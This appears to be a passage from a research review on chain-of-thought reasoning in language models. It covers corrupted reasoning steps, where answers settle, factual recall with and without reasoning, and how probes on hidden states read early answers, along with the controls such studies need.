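On GSM8K, Gemma ignored the corrupted step in 94.5% of cases. Jia and Mu attribute this to shortcuts that reach the answer without the written steps. However, the model can work out the answer again after the corruption, so the experiment does not show that it had the answer from the start.

In one of their examples, a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more. In the corrupted step, she buys 7, for a total of 12, and the model continues, "So she has 8 apples total." The 3 is still in the question, so the model can read it there and redo the addition. Each token it writes gives it another pass to do this. Any correct steps before the corrupted one also remain in the text.

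The selection of questions makes such recoveries more likely. Jia and Mu kept only the 760 of 879 problems that Gemma had already solved, so the model was known to be able to carry out the necessary steps. A model can also recover from corruptions far more often than it can answer correctly before reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B ignored 79.7% of the corruptions on GSM8K, but in the tests described earlier it answered only about a fifth of GSM8K problems correctly without written reasoning.

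The result changes when the model cannot go on writing. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step in GSM8K solutions, cut off the rest and immediately measured the model's preference for the correct answer. Their margin $m$ is the score of the best correct first token minus the score of the best wrong one, rescaled so that models are comparable. The loss is

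$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, for example, the loss is 75%. The average loss was 61.5% for Gemma 2 9B and 96.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are the same two models that mostly recovered in Jia and Mu's experiment.

Ye and colleagues compared the cut chain with a complete one, so the loss combines the effects of the error and the missing steps, as they acknowledge. This matters less for the question of an early answer, since an answer that was secure before the reasoning should survive both. The tests used only 100 problems per task, and a smaller margin does not always mean a different answer. Still, the two experiments together suggest that these models recover on GSM8K mainly by recalculating.

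### Where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues avoided corruption in their main experiment and used forced answering after every sentence. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after $i$ sentences, they place the commitment boundary at the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning, then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of four sentences. The largest rise is 0.60, so the boundary is the third sentence. Real chains often have one rise that is much larger than the others. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

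They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer there, it kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed the same share after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. Part of this gap arises because changing only the later numbers leaves all the reasoning before the boundary intact.

On average, the boundary came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning chain in Gemma 4 26B and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test set. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the task.

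However, they had removed the questions that would test the contrast between recall and calculation. To keep only cases where reasoning made a difference, they dropped every chain for which the model already answered correctly without reasoning, or in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. This makes sense for locating a boundary, because a flat confidence curve has no meaningful largest rise, but it excludes any fact that the model can recall at once. Their four test sets also cover only mathematics (two sets), logic puzzles and graduate science, with no set of plain factual questions. The finding therefore concerns questions that a model cannot answer without reasoning, and for those the subject seems to matter less than the model.

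Some of Gemma's figures are also based on few chains. The method measures confidence from an answer's first token, so it cannot distinguish 49 from 420 when both begin with the token "4". Discarding chains with this problem removed 57% of Gemma's 90 chains on AIME.

A model that reasons at length before settling can still have a boundary early in the chain if it writes much more afterward. If a model settles after 500 tokens and then writes 500 more, its boundary is at 50%. If it checks its work for another 1,500 tokens, the boundary moves to 20%, although the model settled at the same point.

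Figures in *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) suggest that this effect is large. Models settled on an answer after 25 to 27% of the chain with thinking mode on and 39 to 48% with it off, but the chains were four times as long with it on, so the answer settled later in tokens. If a chain has 1,000 tokens without thinking and 4,000 with it, for example, the answer settles after about 390 to 480 tokens without thinking and 1,000 to 1,080 with it. Model size made a detectable difference only with thinking off. Answers settled later on a harder benchmark.

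### Different models on the same questions

Comparing models on identical questions holds the task fixed. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this with eight models and five multiple-choice sets, including CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and GPQA. They compared the answer each model was forced to give before reasoning with its final answer. Reasoning changed the answer in 65% of cases for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

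The instruction-tuned models often matched the distilled ones in final accuracy, so difficulty measured by final accuracy cannot explain this gap. The distilled models were less certain at the start, and their confidence often rose sharply only near the end. They may also be unusually bad at answering when their reasoning is cut off, since they learned from examples in which a long chain of reasoning always came before the answer. Difficulty also had some effect, since on GPQA, the hardest set, reasoning shifted confidence even in models whose confidence barely moved on most other tasks.

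Ye and colleagues found an even larger difference between models on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false deductions about invented creatures, such as whether Sam is a wumpus if all zumpuses are impuses. Three models were right at least 99% of the time. When the researchers corrupted a step and cut the reasoning short, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 84% of its margin and Llama 3.1 8B lost 21%, while Gemma 2 9B's margin grew by 52%. The models depended on the written steps to very different degrees, even though the task was the same and their accuracy was nearly equal.

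Jia and Mu's results for other models also suggest that difficulty isn't the only factor. Llama 3.1 8B got 55% of GSM8K problems right, while Gemma got 75% of MMLU questions right, so GSM8K was harder for Llama than MMLU was for Gemma. Yet Llama followed the error in only 12% of cases on GSM8K, compared with 22% for Gemma on MMLU. The comparison is imperfect because the corruptions differed. A matched test wasn't possible because Llama nearly always stopped writing when Jia and Mu inserted a false statement into its GSM8K solutions.

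A 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 got only 52% of MMLU questions right but followed the error in just 2.7% of cases. Jia and Mu suggest that its training in reasoning taught it to check its work. They conclude that how often a model follows an error depends on both how hard the task is for the model and how the model was trained.

Probes also give different results for different models. On three of the four yes-or-no tasks that Cox and colleagues tested, early answers were much less readable in GPT-OSS 20B than in the instruction-tuned models.

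### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Separating task type from difficulty would require hard recall questions and easy multi-step questions, as well as the usual easy recall and hard multi-step ones. The two easy groups should have the same accuracy after reasoning as each other, and so should the two hard groups. The 95% and 60% below are only examples.

| Questions | Accuracy after reasoning | Early answer if task type decides | Early answer if difficulty decides |
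|---|---|---|---|
| Famous facts | 95% | Readable | Readable |
| Obscure facts | 60% | Readable | Not readable |
| Short chained sums | 95% | Not readable | Readable |
| Long chained sums | 60% | Not readable | Not readable |

The accounts make different predictions only for obscure facts and short sums. Repeating the experiment with several models, and matching the facts and sums on accuracy again for each model, would show how much the result depends on the model.

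The questions would also need stable answers, since no probe can reliably predict an answer that changes from run to run. One could ask the model each question many times and keep only those on which it nearly always gives the same answer, right or wrong. The model could still have an accuracy of 60% on these questions if it consistently got 40% of them wrong. Obscure facts might also need written reasoning, since *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning did not clearly help more on complex factual questions than on simple ones.

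No published study appears to have run this experiment with probes. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, varied difficulty within a single task type by comparing easy and hard MATH problems. After Qwen3-8B had written four tokens, a probe predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. After 32 tokens, the AUCs were 0.84 and 0.76. Difficulty weakened the early signal somewhat, but the probe predicted only whether the answer would be correct. David also limited responses to 512 tokens, so many of the answers counted as wrong may have been unfinished.

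When David pooled the easy and hard problems, the AUC after four tokens was 0.84, higher than in either group alone. A probe can score well on the mixture partly by recognising which problems are hard. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports that most studies that predict success from hidden states do not control for this.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) uses pairs of recall and reasoning prompts built from the same facts about countries, capitals and continents. The pairs are matched in content but not in how accurately the models answer them. Han and colleagues tried to test two models on the same two tasks, but their probes did not train reliably on one of the tasks. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports that both task type and difficulty affect whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. Reasoning was less faithful on factual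 tasks than in logic and mathematics, and also less faithful on very easy and very hard problems.

The twelve-task comparison by Xu and colleagues comes closest to providing half of the experiment. After reasoning, Qwen3-32B was about equally accurate on parity problems and CommonsenseQA questions, but the probe gave confident early readings only on CommonsenseQA. The model was more accurate on GSM8K than on MMLU, but of these two, the probe gave confident early readings only on MMLU. These results suggest that task type, rather than difficulty, sets the dividing line, although they compare accuracy on whole test sets, not individual questions. The other half, a probe on obscure single facts, is still missing. GPQA, the hardest knowledge set in the comparison, is not a substitute because many of its questions also take several steps.

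## Factual questions on which reasoning helps

Written reasoning noticeably helps a model when it has to produce an obscure fact by itself, even if the question takes a single lookup, such as who wrote a little-known book. Reasoning adds little on most of the knowledge tests described earlier, but those tests mostly list the possible answers.

*Thinking to Recall* measured this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning on or off. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. About 90% of these need only one fact. The other half came from EntityQuestions and followed four templates: who wrote a work, who someone is married to, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each mode.

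Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If reasoning raises $p$ from 1% to 3%, pass@1 rises by only two points, but pass@100 rises from 63% to 95%. Pass@k at large $k$ is therefore sensitive to answers that a model rarely gives. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of $k$.

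### Meaningless text in place of the reasoning

Reasoning may help because the extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever their content. The researchers tested this "computational buffer" explanation on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing each chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then having the model answer.

| Accuracy on one attempt (%) | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
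|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler phrase | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Real reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The last row leaves out 25 and 39 questions, so it is not exactly comparable, but on a single attempt the filler produced well over half of the gain. Over many attempts, real reasoning did better than the filler, however long the filler was.

Gemini might also do better because its reasoning mode is on, for example if it saw more training examples in that mode. A second control kept the mode on but used the phrase only once. This did worse than the full-length filler, so the length matters. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini wrongly answered 2019 with reasoning off, correctly answered 2018 with the long filler, and was wrong again with the single phrase. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as the filler grew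 to about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from strings of dots in 2023. Gemini may have learned to use the extra positions through its training in long reasoning.

### Facts that lead to other facts

The other explanation is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from each chain of thought and removed any that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the one Gemini gave. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. It did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length, so extra computation cannot explain the benefit. When they replaced the chain of thought with the list of facts, Gemini did as well on EntityQuestions as with full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

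A fact could still reveal the answer by mentioning it in another context. When a stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the list still outperformed the meaningless text, but by a smaller margin. Even a filtered list may hint at the answer, because Gemini wrote those facts while reasoning towards it.

In one example, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when reasoning was off. Its chain of thought listed the kings in order, and when the researchers supplied that list without the tenth king, Gemini correctly named Birendra. But the question requires counting as well as recall.

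Priming can also mislead the model. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which would explain part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between chains for the same question.

### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

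Reasoning could also raise pass@k by making a model's guesses more varied, so that at least one is more likely to be right. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and also asked whether the model had stored the missing facts at all.

They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and sampled eight responses per question from 13 models. The grade of a question $q$ is the share of its gradable responses that are correct:

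$$g(q)=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}}.$$

They count a fact as stored in a model if $g(q)$ exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia text up to the answer. The model completes the sentence in one task and answers a question about it in the other. Reasoning is off in both so that the model cannot work out the answer in writing.

A model counts as knowing the fact if $g(q)$ exceeds 0.5 on all four questions that leave out the Wikipedia text. Two follow the article's direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two reverse it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

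The table gives results for five of the models. The middle columns show stored facts as percentages of all facts. The last column covers the stored facts that the model could not recall without reasoning, and gives the share it could recall with reasoning.

| Model | Stored (%) | Known without reasoning (%) | Known only with reasoning (%) | Not known either way (%) | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
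| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21 |

In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they did not otherwise recall, but less than 20% of the facts that they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps these models retrieve facts, not deduce them. Reasoning recovered a smaller share of the stored facts in GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, which reason only when prompted to.

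The definitions make the gap between storing and knowing look larger than it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The gains from reasoning do not have this problem, because they are measured on the same four questions with and without reasoning.

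More varied guesses would let a model answer more questions correctly at least once, but would not make it consistently right. The models trained to reason improved in both respects. When prompted to reason, the three larger Gemma 3 models answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer correctly nearly every time, so varied guessing may account for most of the effect in Gemma.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

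Calderon and colleagues used page views to measure how well known a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Reasoning added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Rare facts gained more because Gemini fails to retrieve them more often. Each of these failures is, if anything, harder to fix, since reasoning recovered about 55% of the missing rare facts (20.1 of 36.7 points) but 73% of the missing popular ones (11.3 of 15.4).

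Models also recall a fact less reliably when the question reverses the direction in which the article states it. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the article's direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning raised these figures by 12 and 19 points, which nearly closed the gap.

### Why answer options hide the effect

When Calderon and colleagues turned the same questions into multiple choice, the reversed ones were no longer harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models had stored the link between the two names and could use it when the answer was among the options.

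When a question lists options, the model can recognize the answer instead of retrieving it. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the early layers can look up what the model has stored about Oasis, and later layers only have to check whether the Boardwalk is part of it. Without options, the model has to retrieve Oasis starting from the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, but this explanation is consistent with how a subject's attributes become available at the subject's token. It would also explain why a single pass is more often enough for a multiple-choice question, which leaves less for reasoning to add.

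Models also learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm these facts earlier in training than to state them. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

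Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied a case between recognition and retrieval, in which the model receives only the first token of the answer. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The token may just be a good hint, since a host city of the Olympics that starts with "P" is probably Paris. To test for this, they compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that began the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. The four models tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where 50% would mean no recognition. The models recognised some answers, but the hint probably accounts for part of the improvement.

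Reasoning does not always help with recall. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often frontier models gave the right share price, game score or lottery number. A little reasoning may already achieve most of the gain, and a lottery number has few related facts that could lead to it. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS 20B to think step by step raised its recall by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia and search questions. GPT-OSS reasons before answering even without the instruction, so these gains measure the effect of the instruction, not of reasoning as a whole.

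### More computation or more steps in sequence?

*Thinking to Recall* describes the computational buffer as a way around the depth limit of a single pass. But He and colleagues point out that filler adds positions, not depth. Gemini's gain from filler is therefore evidence that some facts need more computation, but not that they need more sequential steps. The extra positions may allow more lookups in parallel.

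Priming is serial, because a later pass can start from a fact the model has written down. However, a factual question does not require any particular sequence. Many different related facts might help the model recall the author of a book, and on another attempt it may recall the name at once. In a chained sum, the model needs the value of C to find B, unless it knows a shortcut.

An early probe cannot distinguish these cases, since the answer would be missing before the reasoning in all of them. Having the model process filler, or meaningless text, could help separate them. If an answer becomes readable during the filler, the model needed more computation. If it becomes readable only after the model has written related facts or intermediate values, the model needed the content of what it wrote.

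### What a probe should find before the reasoning

If a model recalls a rare fact only with reasoning, a probe should not be able to read the final answer at the end of an open-ended question. If the question lists the options, the probe should often be able to read the answer at that point. Answers about rare facts should therefore be harder to read before the model reasons than answers about popular ones, even though both take a single lookup.

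Hidden states may nevertheless contain more than a model can express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three models a question together with a candidate answer and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to judge whether the candidate was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But the candidate was part of the input, so this is again recognition and does not show that the answer was readable from the question alone.

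No published study appears to have tested this. An ordinary probe, with one row of weights per answer, could not learn most rare answers because they occur only once. The test would need a probe that maps hidden states to the model's whole vocabulary. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trained a probe of this kind on single-fact questions without a chain of thought, using the first token of the correct answer as the target, so the method is feasible.

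Other experiments cover parts of the question. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes often exceeded 90% accuracy at identifying the option a model would choose, but the options were provided. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado and Hawthorne, 2025) used probes on hidden states after trivia questions and before the first output token. These probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, not what it would be.

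*MicroLens* (2026) comes closest, looking for the answer word in the model's hidden states on open-ended questions, before any reasoning. When Gemma 3 4B had to name the capital of the country with a certain landmark, "Canberra" was the top-ranked word at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia". But the study's 100 single-fact questions are about school science and national capitals, and Gemma answered 80 of them correctly.

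## Whether a successful probe shows a decision

A probe can predict a model's final answer before the model has settled on it. A hidden state has to contain whatever the model is about to write, and if that is the answer, the probe's success is not evidence that the model has decided. Han and colleagues raised this problem in November 2026 and designed a test for it.

Suppose a model has to use a set of rules to pick one of five code names. It writes "Rule 2 excludes Falcon" and concludes much later that the answer is Heron. Just before the model writes either name, its hidden state must contain enough information to produce that name. A final-answer probe will therefore do well right before "Heron", whether the model settled on Heron long ago or only at that moment.

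Han and colleagues measured this on DecisionDepth, a synthetic task with several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved it 98.7% of the time. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, a probe identified the answer in 18.2% of cases, about the rate of guessing. The probe's accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the name and 85.7% one token before it, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after it.

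Xu and colleagues also found that hidden states can be used to predict only a short way ahead. In their specially trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often for later ones.

The results for the chained sums are ambiguous in the same way. Each value became readable at the letter or equals sign just before its digit, so those late readings may show only that the model was about to write the digit. The finding that the values were hard to read earlier still holds.

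### Two targets at the same position

To separate the two explanations, Han and colleagues looked for the first point in a response where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At that token they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate the model would name next, $M$, and the other to predict the final answer, $F$. Because $M$ and $F$ always differ at these positions, a hidden state that contains only the next name cannot help the final-answer probe by happening to match the final answer.

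The two targets need different baselines. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one, so a probe that has only learned to avoid the right answer would find it $1/(K-1)$ of the time. With five candidates, the baselines are 20% and 25%. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own baseline:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\right],$$

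where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems, since the number of candidates varies. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes found the next mention in 96.6% of cases (baseline 23.4%) and the final answer in 22.1% (baseline 18.6%). This gives

$$(0.966-0.234)-(0.221-0.186)=0.732-0.035=0.697,$$

or 0.696 before rounding. A gap of zero would mean that both probes beat their baselines equally, and a negative gap that the final answer was easier to read.

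Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 0.575 on the same task. Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of 0.511 on logical deduction puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, but that figure includes positions after the model had named the answer, because too few responses had a suitable position.

In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state just before one name with the state from just before another name in the same response. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The change in name is almost inevitable, because the state just before a name has to determine that name. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, which suggests that a model can mention a different candidate without changing its conclusion.

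The main result covers only correct responses in which the model named a wrong candidate first, which left 353 of 1,040 for Qwen3.5-4B. The result also does not show that successful probes in other studies were reading the next mention, which Han and colleagues say remains untested.

### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues then ran a similar comparison on MMLU with Qwen3-8B and found the opposite. The table gives the results for both tasks and the main differences in method.

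| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Reasoning | Requested in the prompt | Built-in thinking mode |
| Positions | Just before the first wrong candidate | Anywhere in the reasoning where the next option letter differs from the final answer |
| Input to the probe | One hidden state | Hidden states from the whole text so far |
| Next mention, points above baseline | 73.2 | 23.0 |
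| Final answer, points above baseline | 3.5 | 62.8 |

The MMLU figures come from 467 questions and one of two layers chosen in advance. The other layer gave almost the same difference.

The probe could predict the model's final answer well before the model had referred to any option by its letter, scoring 40.2 points above the baseline. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have scored only 17.5 points above the baseline, so the probe was not just copying recent text. Even on the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

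These results support the finding by Boppana and colleagues that probes could read MMLU answers early in much larger models. However, the search for mentions covered only answer letters. The model may have discussed an option in words before it wrote any letter, and some of the early signal could come from that text.

The size of the difference is also hard to interpret, because the final answer is an easier target for a probe than the next mention. The final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next mention keeps changing. One letter per question is enough to get every final answer right, but even the best single letter would match the next mention only 57.7% of the time.

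### Why the order reverses

The two experiments differ in task, model, probe, positions and type of reasoning, so any of these could have reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of task and model by running both tasks on both models with the MMLU method.

The attempt failed on DecisionDepth because the next-mention probes did not train properly. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of the 12 probes reduced their error on the training data. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three main probes at each layer ended with a larger error than it started with. Rules fixed beforehand did not allow a result from either model under these conditions, so there was no DecisionDepth result to compare with MMLU.

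Qwen3.5-4B did give a result on MMLU, but only after Han and colleagues relaxed one of their checks, so they call it exploratory. At one layer, the final answer was 35.6 points further above its baseline than the next mention was. Results for the same model therefore favoured the next mention on one task and the final answer on the other. The choice of model alone is unlikely to explain this reversal, but the task, probe, positions and type of reasoning all changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them caused it.

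### Early answers that do not last

A model may really have an answer early and still drop it later, as DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do on the Python question. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from different stages of its training. Without reasoning, two of these versions got 98 and 99% of 100 sums with two- or four-digit numbers right. When Dalton supplied two thirds of a written solution and forced an answer, accuracy was only 17 to 22%, compared with 89 to 96% when the solution was complete.

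Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation may make the model more likely to answer with the partial results it has just written. Errors in the text can also make the model give a wrong answer when it could have given the right one directly. On ten of the sums, both versions were right without reasoning, but the earlier version had written a solution that ended in a wrong answer. When given these solutions, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums and the later version on seven.

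Scalena and colleagues used forced answering to distinguish temporary guesses from the final answer. After each sentence, they checked whether the model's confidence had moved more than halfway from its level without reasoning to its level after the full chain. If it had, and the forced answer differed from the final one, they labelled the sentence a temporary guess. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b gave its temporary guesses an average probability of 69%, and the same guesses often appeared in separate responses to the same problem.

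Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found hints of this in Qwen3-8B with a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo read the hidden states with a second language model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. From the states just before the recommendation, this second model answered "walk" for five of the six responses that then recommended driving. It usually answered "drive" on unrelated text, so a bias towards "walk" does not explain the result, but six responses are too few to establish a pattern.

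### When a probe finds nothing

Conversely, a failed probe does not show that the model has no answer yet. Han and colleagues' probes failed in two cases on MMLU. In one, a probe at the end of the question, before any reasoning, predicted the final answer 26.6% of the time, slightly less than the 27.6% they would have got by always choosing the most common answer position. In the other, they could not read answers early from the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

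They do not think either result contradicts Boppana and colleagues, who used different models, prompts, layers and probes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they pooled only 64 tokens, while Boppana and colleagues pooled all the text so far. One of their own checks on that model also failed. A next-mention probe trained on shuffled labels should have scored about 33% but scored 42.6%, because models tend to discuss options in order. Boppana and colleagues' average for the same model was well above chance, but it includes the end of the response, where answers are easy to read.

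The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports another case in which probes could predict the answer only late in the reasoning. It tested linear probes on Gemma 3 27B with two-option questions from MMLU-Pro, and their accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of the reasoning. But each prediction used a single token, the probes were trained on only 500 questions, and they covered only the last 100 tokens of chains that averaged 260. Their target was also the correct answer rather than Gemma's, and Gemma was wrong on 14% of the questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether Gemma's own answer was present at the start.

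To check whether a probe could have found an answer on DecisionDepth, Han and colleagues added the vector for the correct candidate to each hidden state at different strengths, retrained the probe, and measured how often it found the answer.

| Planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 97.5 | 86.7 |
| 10% strength | 31.7 | 28.9 |
| 3% strength | 24.9 | 21.7 |
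| None | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Guessing | 18.6 | 19.2 |

The probe did better with the planted signal at 10% strength than it had on the unaltered states, so it could detect a fairly weak signal. But a model may not store its answer in the form that the researchers planted, just as it may not store digits along a straight line. On the logical deduction puzzles, the probe did no better than guessing when the signal was at 10% strength, so its low final-answer score there is weaker evidence that the answer was absent.

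A probe might also fail because it is too simple. To test this, Han and colleagues trained four probes of different sizes on DecisionDepth states from before the reasoning, the largest with 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% for the smallest probe to 95.9% for the largest. On new problems, it stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, about the rate of guessing, so the larger probes had only memorised the training problems. This makes it less likely that the model holds a hidden answer before it reasons, but Han and colleagues did not repeat the test at the later positions used for the emission gap.

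Addition provides a natural example of a failed probe. Dalton's probes predicted the digits of the result from the hidden state at the end of the prompt with 22.8% accuracy, below a baseline of 25.2%, even though the models could answer most of the sums directly. The models may compute the digits only when they write them, as they seem to do with chained sums. The probes may also have had too little training data, since Dalton used at most 192 problems and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Probes trained on the same states did find some information about carries, with an accuracy of 71 to 74% against a baseline of 57%.

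Small technical details can also make a probe fail. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that a probe on Mistral 7B performed near chance when the software accidentally put two start markers before the text, and that correcting this changed the result. In Jo's experiment, the reader identified the recommendation in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, but in 11 of 16 when asked whether it would say "walk" or "drive". Both questions were about the same hidden states, from a point when the model was already writing its recommendation.

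### How these errors could affect the contrast between tasks

A model may name the likely answer to a recall question soon after it starts to reason, but on a calculation it usually writes intermediate values first and names the answer near the end. A probe that detects only the answer the model is about to write would therefore find it earlier on recall questions, even if the model settled on its answers at the same relative point in both kinds of question.

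A weak probe could also widen the gap by missing more answers on calculations, either because it was trained on other questions or because the numbers have an unfamiliar form. Those answers would then seem to arrive late. Suppose a perfect measurement would find an early answer in 50% of recall questions and 35% of calculations. If upcoming mentions add 15 points to the recall figure and a poor probe takes 15 points off the calculation figure, the measured gap is 45 points instead of 15. If the true rates were equal, the same errors would produce a gap of 30 points.

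The comparison between MMLU and GPQA could involve the second error, because Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU. A similar transfer failed in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), where probes were trained to predict whether Qwen3-8B would speak up in a group conversation. Probes trained on short reconstructed excerpts performed near chance on full conversations, although probes trained on full conversations could read the decision by the end of the reasoning.

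Upcoming mentions matter much less for readings taken before the reasoning starts, because the next words are then usually a stock opening and hidden states contain little about words much further ahead. Upcoming mentions therefore cannot easily explain the near-perfect readings that Cox and colleagues took at the colon. Direct answering avoids both errors because it uses no probe. The errors matter more for curves that follow a probe through a response and for small differences between tasks.

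### Controls for a comparison across tasks

No published comparison of recall and calculation appears to include all of these controls:

- The model, prompt style, probe design and reading positions should be the same for every task. Each task needs its own training data, in similar amounts, so that a failure to transfer does not look like a late answer.
- At positions within the reasoning, a second probe should predict the next candidate that the model will mention. Its baseline has to allow for the order in which models discuss the options.
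- A classifier that sees only the question text should set another baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that probing studies often omit this. Before reasoning, Mendi and Bent could predict Qwen3-8B's decision with an AUC of 0.664 from hidden states and 0.631 from the text alone, so the hidden states added very little.
- Each probe needs a counterpart trained on shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* also shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which shows whether a probe has learned more than where in the chain a state comes from.
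- Near-copies of a question must not appear in both the training and the test set, and researchers should choose the layer without looking at the test results. In one experiment in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, paired examples with opposite labels pushed accuracy down to 24% when they were split between the two sets. Keeping each pair together raised it to 56%.
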